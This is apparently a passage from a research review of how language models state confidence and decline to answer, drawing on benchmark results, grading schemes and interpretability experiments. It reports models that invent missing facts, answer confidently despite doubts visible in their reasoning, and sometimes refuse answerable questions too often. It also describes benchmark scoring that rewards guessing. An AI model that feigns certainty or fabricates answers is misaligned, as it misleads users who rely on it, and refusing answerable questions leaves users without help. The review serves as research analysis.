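Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was also lower on mathematics and science questions, the subjects on which reasoning training concentrates. These results are the opposite of what might be expected if reasoning helped a model notice that a question can't be answered. When a question lacked information needed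 to answer it, the reasoning models often invented that information and then solved the resulting problem.

More reasoning did not reliably increase abstention. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained just as often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answers left out, so these models had in some sense registered the problem and answered anyway.

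The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, released a copy after each stage of its post-training, so the effect of each stage on abstention can be compared. Abstention on most kinds of question improved while the model learned from example replies and from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then fell after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, however, abstention dropped sharply as soon as the model began learning from examples. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained few such questions, and that a reward for clear-cut correct answers discourages doubt. They did not test either explanation by changing the training.

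They also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, describing the situations in which a model should not answer. The prompt raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many unnecessary refusals. At least some of the failures therefore come from models' default behaviour.

### How often strong models decline questions they would get wrong

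The results on unanswerable questions don't show how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. SimpleQA, the hard factual test from Tao and colleagues' hedging experiment, is more informative because all 4,326 of its questions have an answer. Kalai and colleagues gave it to four models without telling them any scoring rule. They report accuracy and the score with a one-point penalty. The other figures in the table are derived from these two, and are accurate to within a few hundredths for the scores and one or two percentage points for the percentages.

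| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | −0.83 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | −0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | −0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, while the other models declined between 1% and 7%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 and Grok 4, although both got 12 percentage points more of the questions right. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever declined, but it got so many more questions right that it still had the best score. With a penalty of 3, all four would have scored higher by declining every question. The prompt didn't mention these penalties, so the scores measure the models' default behaviour. All four also scored below zero when the prompt announced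 a penalty of 3 or 9. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and caution that this is not a controlled comparison.

In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), eleven models answered 1,273 medical exam questions under five penalty conditions and never abstained, though several did abstain on graduate-level science questions.

RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, covers newer models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports its results for 16 models on 200 cases. The models had to diagnose each case and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know" for a score of zero. A high-confidence diagnosis earned full points if it was correct and lost the same number if it was wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

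Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on RadLE but not the highest score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a human. According to the test's developers, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medical use attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. A model can lose points on the main score by misreading scans, stating too much confidence or not declining, and the score alone doesn't show which.

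The company Cortico's own benchmark, *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, includes some of the latest models. On 900 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.8, a difference too small to show which is better. Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, lower than the score for escalating every patient. These results are hard to compare with scores from other tests because Cortico designed its own scoring rules and has demoted one that failed a validation check.

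Models from the same period evidently differ a great deal in how often they decline to answer, and capability alone does not explain the differences. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false answers by having it decline more often, while Grok 4.5 gives more false answers than its predecessor although it has more factual knowledge.

### Whether grading rewards guessing

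Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula above, this makes λ zero, so the answer threshold is also zero and guessing is the best policy at any confidence above that. For example, a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores 0.01 points on average, while an abstention scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom did the work at OpenAI, argue that this is a major reason why models keep stating falsehoods, and compare models to students who are always sitting an exam. They found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they tend to select for guessing even without intending to.

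A model that has only learned to predict text will sometimes invent facts that its training data rarely mention. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on these errors under simplifying assumptions, including that the model's token probabilities are calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to decline those questions, but right-or-wrong grading gives developers little reason to train it that way.

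OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA to show that accuracy can be misleading. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. With one point per right answer and no penalty for errors, o4-mini ranks first, but a penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning training alone does not prevent a model from declining.

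Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that guessing raises benchmark scores and that a method for reducing errors lowers them, but they don't show that any model guesses because its developers care about those scores. Tülu 3 abstained less when it was rewarded for correct answers, which is more direct evidence, though it comes from one family of models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning. Raising this reward reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy somewhat, so the reward in training does control how often a model declines. That leaderboards have the same influence through developers' choices remains an inference.

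The incentive to guess can't be the whole explanation either. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 33% of SimpleQA questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 1%, although both faced much the same public benchmarks. Developers can evidently resist the pressure, or at least weigh it differently. In the medical test with hidden questions, abstaining was the right answer and the prompt stressed its importance, but models still picked a treatment or diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to guess on earlier tests and continued to do so.

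Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to exaggerate its stated confidence. A model that guesses "Canberra" and says it is 10% sure gets the same point as one that claims 95%. So this grading may explain why models answer when they should decline, but their high stated confidence needs another explanation.

### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines more questions will usually decline some that it would have got right. Kalai and colleagues measured this loss by having each model answer a SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. The model gave the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise. The table shows the changes in percentage points and the penalty above which this check raises the score, both calculated from the scores in the paper.

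| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for every right answer it withheld, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. The check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true for questions about drug doses, but it may not be for a pub quiz or a brainstorming session, where the user can ignore a bad answer but loses a useful one.

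Weaker models lose more right answers when they are warned about wrong ones. In the test by Madhusudhan and colleagues, such a warning cut Mistral 7B's errors on answerable MMLU questions from 44% to 16%, but it also cut the model's right answers from 47% to 27%. That meant 139 fewer wrong answers and about 100 fewer right ones. The model became much more cautious but only a little better at choosing which questions to decline.

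Instructions and training can also make stronger models decline too often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering questions without evidence, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Wen and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" made models refuse too often. Training on pairs of better and worse replies can reduce the problem, but may cause it again if the pairs favour refusal.

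No single penalty suits every use, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each test question. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high, without ranking lower on accuracy leaderboards. They acknowledge that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a real question. Outside a test, the model would have to infer that a mistake about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about what an acronym stands for.

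## The argument that verbalised confidence and abstention were studied apart and conflated

Most of the experiments described so far measure either how confident a model says it is or how often it declines to answer. A critic could object that researchers have studied the two separately, have sometimes counted one as the other, and have therefore missed cases in which a model's stated confidence and its willingness to answer do not match. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

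Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, come close to making this argument. They write that previous studies treat abstention as a different issue from verbalised confidence, citing the survey by Wen and colleagues. They also say that earlier work conflates words such as "might" with numerical scores, citing *Navigating the Grey Area*, but they don't say that anyone has conflated confidence with abstention. Evidence for that claim has to come from the scoring rules of individual studies.

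### Whether researchers studied them separately

Most calibration experiments require an answer and a confidence percentage, so the model has no approved way to decline. Michael and colleagues, for instance, left out replies such as "I'm not sure". Most abstention tests record whether the model answered but don't require it to state its confidence.

Researchers on both sides also distinguish their work from the other kind. Kirichenko and colleagues contrast their benchmark, which tests what models say unprompted, with work that prompts models to state their uncertainty. ffrench-Constant and colleagues complain that several recent benchmarks focus on abstention instead of testing the probabilities models state.

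The survey by Wen and colleagues, which Mazzaccara and colleagues cite, is weaker evidence that verbalised confidence and abstention were studied separately. Wen and colleagues include stated confidence scores among the methods for deciding when a model should abstain. They describe the typical approach as estimating a model's confidence and having it abstain when the estimate falls below a threshold. The separation they criticise is between the three grounds for refusal in their definition.

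There is also a clear counterexample in *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested eleven models on about 13,300 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions rested on a false premise, and others asked about something invented, such as the capital of "Eprurg". One prompt asked for an answer, and a separate prompt asked the model to rate its confidence about the question from 0 to 10. The researchers identified refusals by searching for key phrases, then compared the refusal rate at each level of confidence.

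GPT-4 was the best at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, refusing 65.1% of the former and 12.1% of the latter. Claude 2 refused more often when its stated confidence was low, and its answers were more often right when its stated confidence was high. But it refused very few of the real search queries into which the researchers had inserted an invented noun. The base version of Llama 2 13B rarely refused and could not use the confidence scale effectively. The chat version used the scale, but its ratings were less well calibrated than those of the best commercial models.

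This experiment measured both behaviours on the same questions, three years before most of the work that does so. It has two limitations. The rating applied to the question rather than a particular answer, so it is closer to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) measure than to verbalised confidence in an answer. The prompts also specified no penalty for a wrong answer, so it is impossible to say at what level of confidence a model should have refused.

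Liu and colleagues expected a well-calibrated model's refusal rate to fall along a diagonal line as its confidence rises. Such a decline is evidence that confidence and abstention are related, but a model that decides well would switch from declining to answering at a single threshold. If a correct answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, the model should decline every question on which its confidence is below 50% and answer every question above that. If it declined 30% of the questions on which it had a calibrated confidence of 70%, it would give up an expected 0.4 points on each one it declined.

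*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, covers both abstention and verbalised confidence. Graders label each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and in a calibration test, models give a best guess with a percentage for their confidence. Models tended to be right more often when they stated higher confidence, but their percentages were poorly calibrated. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that, in the SimpleQA work, OpenAI's o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and also left more questions unattempted.

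Because that comparison uses overall results for each model, it can't show whether the questions o1 declined were the ones on which it would have stated low confidence. So researchers did measure confidence and abstention together before 2026, but they seldom matched the two question by question, and these early studies did not do so with a known penalty for errors.

### Scoring a hedge as an abstention

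The claim of conflation is easiest to check in the instructions researchers give to graders. Kirichenko and colleagues gave their grader, a small Llama model, both "I don't know" and "I am not sure" as examples of abstention. Under the same instructions, a model also abstains if it asks for clarification or answers an ambiguous question once for each possible meaning. An approximate answer to a question about recent events counts as abstention if the model adds that its information may be out of date.

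This convention is mostly sensible for questions that have no proper answer. One example in the instructions asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. The reply "Leopards don't have wings" shows that the model has noticed the problem, which is what the benchmark is meant to test, though the reply is not a refusal in the ordinary sense. A rule that accepted only "I don't know" would wrongly mark it as a failure.

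The convention is more of a problem when a reply expresses doubt but still gives an answer. In the dog and prednisone example, a model might write that it isn't sure but that 50 mg is a typical dose. The grader could count this as an abstention, although the owner now has a number to act on. The people who labelled a sample of 300 replies to test the grader distinguished full from partial abstentions, but the grader could only answer yes or no.

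The grader also saw a label stating whether the question called for abstention, with a warning that the label might be wrong. The label could have changed the grader's decision in borderline cases. The grader's 88% agreement with human judgements limits the overall error this could have caused, but the label would matter most for partial abstentions.

On answerable questions, counting hedges as abstentions changes a model's measured accuracy. The model from the earlier example gets 42 of 60 questions right at 95% confidence and 20 of 40 right at 70%. It could answer all 100 but begin each of the 40 less confident answers with "I'm not sure, but". If hedged answers count as answers, its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 62%. If they count as abstentions, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy rises to 70%. The replies are the same, but the broader definition of abstention excludes 20 right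 answers and 20 wrong ones that a user would have read.

### Scoring a refusal as a percentage

ffrench-Constant and colleagues merge the two in the other direction by scoring a refusal, or a reply that their program could not read, as a random guess at 25% confidence. They had a good reason. Models may refuse most often on hard questions, so leaving out the refusals would make those models look better calibrated than they are.

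The effect can be noticeable. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer in 18.7% of cases and had a Brier score of 0.133. Those cases received the random-guess baseline score, 0.1875 on average, so its score on the remaining questions must have been about 0.12. That would put it roughly level with GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting.

But the researchers supplied the 25% themselves, and it often does not describe what the model knew. Most refusals came on questions about exact words from books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model that knows the fifth word of a chapter and declines to quote it gets the same score as one that has never seen the book. The Claude and newer Gemini models almost never refused and stated lower percentages instead, so their results almost entirely measure verbalised confidence, whereas nearly a fifth of GPT-5 Nano's "stated" confidence is the assumed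 25%.

The confidence value assigned to a refusal also matters, because a large number of refusals can shift a calibration score a long way in either direction. Under the 25% rule, a model that refused every question could expect a better Brier score than five of the fifteen models tested. Tao and colleagues instead counted a refusal as zero confidence in their hedging experiment. If a refusal also counts as a wrong answer, a model that refuses everything has an ECE and a Brier score of zero, the best possible values. Both rules are defensible, since 25% is the chance of guessing correctly among four options and an open question offers almost no chance of a lucky guess.

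*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a confidence prompt adapted from SimpleQA and reports that when models say they don't know, the percentage they state is almost always close to zero. Under that prompt, the convention of recording a refusal as zero loses hardly any information. But a model with low confidence won't necessarily refuse, since it may state 10% and still give an answer. The paper also reports that models across families put high confidence on wrong answers, so neither refusals nor low percentages identify those errors.

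### Defining abstention by a cut-off or an outcome

Some work defines abstention as confidence below a cut-off, so the two cannot disagree. This definition is correct when a program withholds the answers. If a company hides every answer with a stated confidence below 80%, its users see an abstention exactly when the model states less than 80%, whatever the model would have done on its own. Plaut and colleagues used a cut-off on token probabilities in this way.

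Several metrics in the survey by Wen and colleagues also rely on cut-offs. For example, a researcher can rank answers by confidence, progressively remove the least confident ones and plot the accuracy of the rest against coverage. The curve shows how useful the confidence would be for choosing which questions to answer. A model that has never declined a question can have an excellent curve, so the curve is not evidence about the model's own decisions to answer or abstain.

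The survey's formula for abstention recall mixes the decision to answer with its outcome. It can be written as

recall = correct abstentions / (correct abstentions + all wrong answers)

The denominator of recall includes wrong answers to answerable questions. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with a calibrated confidence of 95% and gets 5 wrong. Its recall is zero, as if it should have declined those five. But it couldn't distinguish them from the other 95, and answering all 100 was the better choice for any penalty below 19 points per error. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving answerable questions out of their recall figures.

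All these rules have sensible uses, and few researchers who adopt them claim that confidence and abstention are the same thing. The rules cause harm when someone reads the result as evidence about the behaviour the rule replaced. This can happen with accuracy figures that leave out hedged answers, or with calibration figures that include invented percentages.

### Three models with the same stated confidence

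Merging stated confidence and abstention would do no harm if they always agreed. Extending the 100-question example shows how they might disagree. Suppose three models would give the same answers to all 100 questions with the same stated confidence, but differ in which questions they decline when allowed to. Model A declines the 40 questions on which it would state 70% confidence. Model B declines 40 questions at random. Model C declines none.

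A researcher who requires an answer to every question will find no difference between the three, which all have an ECE of 0.23 and an AUROC of 0.60. The table shows their results when they may abstain, with expected values for B.

| Model | Coverage | Wrong answers | ECE on answers given | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 18 | 0.25 | 42 | 24 | −12 |
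| B | 60% | 22.8 | about 0.23 | 37.2 | 14.4 | −31.2 |
| C | 100% | 38 | 0.23 | 62 | 24 | −52 |

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, A gains 42 points for its right answers and loses 54 for its 18 wrong ones, for a score of −12. B answers 60 questions with an expected accuracy of 62%, so its expected score is 37.2 − 68.4 = −31.2. C gains 62 points and loses 114, for a score of −52. All three would have done better by declining every question, which would have scored zero.

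A loses 12 points even though it does exactly what its stated confidence recommends. With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, and A answers at 95% and declines at 70%. But only 70% of its answers at 95% confidence are right, which is below the threshold. If A had stated the calibrated values for its two groups of questions, 70% and 50%, under the same rule it would have declined every question. Its loss is therefore due to overconfidence alone. B loses a further 19.2 points on average because its choice of which questions to answer is unrelated to its confidence.

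The usual summary figures can mislead here. A and B have the same abstention rate, so counting refusals alone can't distinguish them. A also has the highest ECE when it is calculated only on the answers given, even though A gives the fewest wrong answers. This is because A declined the 40 questions at 70%, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller, and answered the group where it was larger. A model can therefore appear less well calibrated because it chose better which questions to decline.

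Confidence combined with a threshold cannot fully explain abstention, because B declines some questions at 95% confidence and answers others at 70%. A threshold would explain C, which behaves as if errors carried no penalty. C has the best score when there is no penalty and ties with A when the penalty is 1. A difference in how often two models decline therefore doesn't show that either ignores its confidence, since they may only have set different thresholds.

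B is an extreme case, and real models are probably not much like it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested. But that relation could still be loose enough for the two measures to give different results for the same model.

### Words, refusals and scores in one small model

Mazzaccara and colleagues compared three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They used 450 short stories, 150 in which the evidence settles a question and 300 in which it leaves the question open. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. If the story rules out the white and black cases, the stamp must be in the yellow one, but if it rules out only the black case, the stamp might be there.

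The researchers ran the stories through the model with three different prompts:

- In the wording test, they started the reply with the words "The stamp" and let the model continue. Another model, Claude Haiku, then judged whether the result expressed certainty ("is") or uncertainty ("might be").
- In the abstention test, the prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it could not determine the answer. Any other reply counted as certainty.
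- In the numerical test, the prompt asked for a confidence score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). Only a 5 counted as certainty.

The model consistently expressed certainty when the evidence justified it. The table shows how often it also expressed certainty when the evidence left the question open. The counts come directly from the paper's results or are calculated from them.

| Form of expression | False certainty | Share |
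|---|---|---|
| Wording | 33 of 239 | 14% |
| Abstention | 82 of 300 | 27% |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 of 300 | 80% |

The wording test has fewer cases because Mazzaccara and colleagues left out 61 replies. In 44, the model expressed uncertainty and then listed all the remaining possibilities, and in the other 17 it repeated what the story had ruled out. None of the 61 was a false claim of certainty. Including them would lower the figure for wording to 11%, so leaving them out did not create the difference between the tests.

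The totals also imply that abstention and the scores conflicted. The model said "I don't know" in 218 of the 300 open stories and gave the top score in 241. These add up to 459, so in at least 159 stories, more than half, the model must have declined to answer under one prompt and stated maximum confidence under another. It would have seemed extremely overconfident in a study that used only the scores, but fairly cautious in one that used only refusals.

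The scores in the numerical test may not mean what they appear to mean, because the model rated its confidence without first giving an answer. It might have given a 5 because it was certain that the story left the question open. Also, only the abstention prompt told the model what to do when the information was insufficient, which may have made refusals more common. A fairer test would have the model answer yes or no and then rate that answer, and would separately offer it the chance to decline the same question.

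The ranking of the three forms may not hold in other languages either. In English, wording was the least overconfident form. When the researchers translated the wording test, the model handled 64% of the open stories correctly in Chinese and only 44% in Italian, but nobody tested abstention or scores in those languages.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked inside the model for features that produce expressions of uncertainty. They used transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP blocks with many separate features that can be examined and changed one by one. From the middle layers, they selected 20 features that were more active in the open stories and that made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word and "is" or "did" less likely.

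These features strongly affected the model's wording. Switching them off in open stories the model had handled correctly reduced its success rate from 99% to zero, while switching off randomly chosen features made no difference. Switching off the 20 leading features for certainty had no effect on the stories with a definite answer. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default and that a small group of features has to override this before it will hedge.

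The same 20 features affected refusals as well, but hardly touched the scores. The researchers amplified them in cases where the model had been falsely certain:

| Form of expression | Cases of false certainty | Corrected by amplifying the features |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 34 | 32 |
| Abstention | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

(The paper counts 33 cases of false certainty in wording in one place and 34 in another.)

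Hedging and saying "I don't know" therefore seem to share part of their mechanism in this model. That gives some support to researchers who group the two together, although the model still failed to refuse in most of the cases where it should have. The result for the scores is harder to interpret because, in the cases of false certainty, the model already gave the number 5 an average probability of 95%. The features may be irrelevant to the score, or the same boost may have been too weak to change it.

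The results fit Mazzaccara and colleagues' complaint about words and numbers. In their experiment, the sharpest division was between the numerical score and the other two forms of expression, not between confidence and abstention. But the experiment tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles where the uncertainty comes from the story. The model may behave differently when it has to judge the limits of its own knowledge.

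### Fewer refusals after reasoning training

Zeng and colleagues tested factual knowledge using SimpleQA and FreshQA, a smaller set that includes questions with false premises. They compared ordinary chat models with two kinds of reasoning model. One kind had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, and the other had also received reinforcement learning on coding or mathematics. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, at a much larger scale. They prompted each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%.

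The table shows how many questions in the two sets each model declined, with its accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA.

| Model | Type | Questions declined | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | chat | 1,136 | 6.0% | 0.625 |
| R1-Distill 14B | imitation | 102 | 5.7% | 0.719 |
| DeepCoder 14B | imitation and reinforcement | 103 | 5.3% | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | chat | 2,492 | 5.3% | 0.623 |
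| R1-Distill 32B | imitation | 76 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| Skywork 32B | imitation and reinforcement | 63 | 6.8% | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | 480 | 21.4% | 0.515 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 81 | 29.7% | 0.324 |

In every family, the reasoning models declined far fewer questions than the chat model. Calibration was worse than the chat model's in the 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, almost the same in Skywork 32B, and much better in DeepSeek-R1 than in its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Someone who used the number of refusals to estimate how well a model judges its own knowledge would have ranked DeepSeek-V3 above DeepSeek-R1, the opposite of their ranking by the calibration of their stated percentages.

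Zeng and colleagues calculated the ECE only on questions that a model attempted. As the example of model A shows, such figures can change just because a model declines different questions. They therefore also compared models on the questions that both the chat model and the reasoning models of the same size had attempted, and the pattern remained. The ECE was 0.591 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.600 for Skywork, and 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.317 for DeepSeek-R1.

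DeepSeek-R1 and Skywork had both nearly stopped saying "I don't know", but R1 stated lower confidence than Skywork on the questions that only the reasoning models attempted. R1 got 11.4% of these right, with an ECE of 0.371. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so R1's average confidence was at most 49%. Skywork got 3.2% right, with an ECE of 0.653. With so few right answers, almost all of that error has to be overconfidence, which puts Skywork's average confidence between about 62% and 69%.

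Zeng and colleagues interpret the loss of refusals as a sign that small reasoning models have become worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge. That is a reasonable reading of Skywork's results, but it is less convincing as a general rule because the prompt asked for a best guess. A model that replies "I don't know" has not followed that instruction, so some of the fall in refusals may be better compliance. A model that guesses and states 20% confidence has complied and still given a useful warning.

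The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the smaller reasoning models did not start from the chat models in the table, and DeepSeek-R1 is not a direct continuation of DeepSeek-V3. The results also don't establish whether reasoning models in general decline to answer less often, since o1 declined more often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA.

The chat models' refusals contained information that their stated confidence lacked. Skywork correctly answered 17.1% of the questions that Qwen2.5 32B also attempted, but only 3.2% of those it declined, so the declined questions were much harder, at least for a related model. On the questions Qwen attempted, its expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.6, so Qwen chose which questions to decline considerably better than its stated confidence would suggest.

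## Whether stated confidence predicts abstention

The comparison of Qwen2.5 32B's refusals with its stated confidence used averages over large groups of questions. A closer test records a model's confidence in each answer before it can abstain, then checks whether it abstains on the questions where its confidence was low. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), by a team led from Google DeepMind, runs this test in four phases.

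### Confidence before the option to abstain

The test used 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. Each had the right answer, a wrong answer similar to it, a less similar one and an unrelated one. For a question about the winner of an engineering award, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate".

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability of the chosen option as token-probability confidence, after correcting it by temperature scaling. This method divides every logit by a constant τ before the softmax:

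P = softmax(L / τ)

The researchers picked the τ that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 other questions. A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With GPT-4o's τ of 4.1, the probabilities in the earlier Canberra example would change from 67%, 24% and 9% to about 42%, 33% and 26%. DeepSeek's token probabilities were so overconfident that they needed a τ of 29.3.

The researchers also asked for verbalised confidence. In a separate query, they showed the model the question with its own answer and had it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

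In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Assuming it otherwise answered as before, abstaining replaced about 337 right answers and about 229 wrong ones. This improves the total score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

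Confidence from the first phase nevertheless helped predict which questions GPT-4o declined. The researchers fitted the curve

P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty)

where σ turns any number into a probability. They measured difficulty by running GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options shuffled and counting how often it was right. When token-probability confidence was 10 points higher, the chance of abstention was about 12 points lower. Difficulty added almost nothing once confidence was in the formula, and neither did a measure of how much relevant text Wikipedia contained. GPT-4o was therefore not simply declining obscure questions.

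Still, confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. On a scale where 0 means no better than assuming the same abstention rate for every question and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence alone scored 0.106. The paper reports that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but the coefficients it prints for the confidence-only model give 56%.

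The other models also abstained more when their token-probability confidence was low, but their overall abstention rates differed widely. DeepSeek abstained on 82.0% of the questions and Qwen 80B on 43.8%, although they were about equally accurate when they had to answer (67.7% and 65.8%). Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27.2%.

The prompt encouraged caution by telling the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. These rates therefore don't indicate how often the models would abstain in ordinary use. Even with this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. The findings apply to models that will abstain when a prompt encourages them to.

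### Changing confidence inside the model

A correlation between confidence and abstention could have a common cause, so in the third phase the researchers intervened on Gemma 3 27B's activations. From questions the model had answered correctly, they selected 25 on which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the margin was small. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave a direction, which the researchers added to the model's activations or subtracted from them while it answered 500 other questions.

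Without this intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2%. The strongest push towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, and accuracy on answered questions was 53.7%.

The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between abstaining and the four answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence. But they had defined the direction partly by the probability of abstaining. Pushing the activations towards those of questions with a higher probability of abstaining should therefore increase abstention, whether or not the direction also represents confidence. They also derived the direction from token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that verbalised confidence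 influences the decision to abstain.

### Instructed thresholds

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to judge privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct, then to answer if this figure was above a threshold T and abstain otherwise. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction closely. The researchers estimated T₅₀, the instructed threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain:

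T₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

Here confidence is the scaled token probability from the first phase, as a percentage. If a model applied the threshold exactly to that probability, T₅₀ would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's T₅₀ was about 46%, so it often abstained even when its confidence was above the threshold. The fitted curve implies that at 60% confidence it would abstain about 40% of the time even with a threshold of zero.

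GPT-4o may have compared the threshold with an internal confidence estimate that differed from its token probability. If so, some of these abstentions would be consistent with the instruction. But each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by only about one point.

DeepSeek came closest to the rule, with a T₅₀ of about 76% at 80% confidence, although it switched from answering to abstaining even more gradually than GPT-4o. Gemma's T₅₀ was about 54%, but only after a search for a suitable prompt. Under GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of the questions at that threshold, so the chosen prompt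 was not the only one that worked. However, the result shows only that Gemma can follow a threshold under a selected prompt.

### What verbalised confidence added

Verbalised confidence predicted abstention in all four models, both when they could abstain freely and when the prompt set a threshold. It remained predictive after adjustment for token probabilities and difficulty. Token probabilities also improved predictions that already used verbalised confidence. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4, so they were not redundant.

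Verbalised confidence was also worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The confidence labels the models chose therefore contained information about their later decisions that did little to identify errors. Gemma also did not seem to abstain because of hidden knowledge of its mistakes. Probing its activations for correctness just before it answered did not help to predict abstention beyond what verbalised confidence and token probabilities already predicted.

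### The decision–truth gap

To find out what stated confidence measures, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well it predicts a model's decision to abstain with how well it predicts whether the answer is right:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

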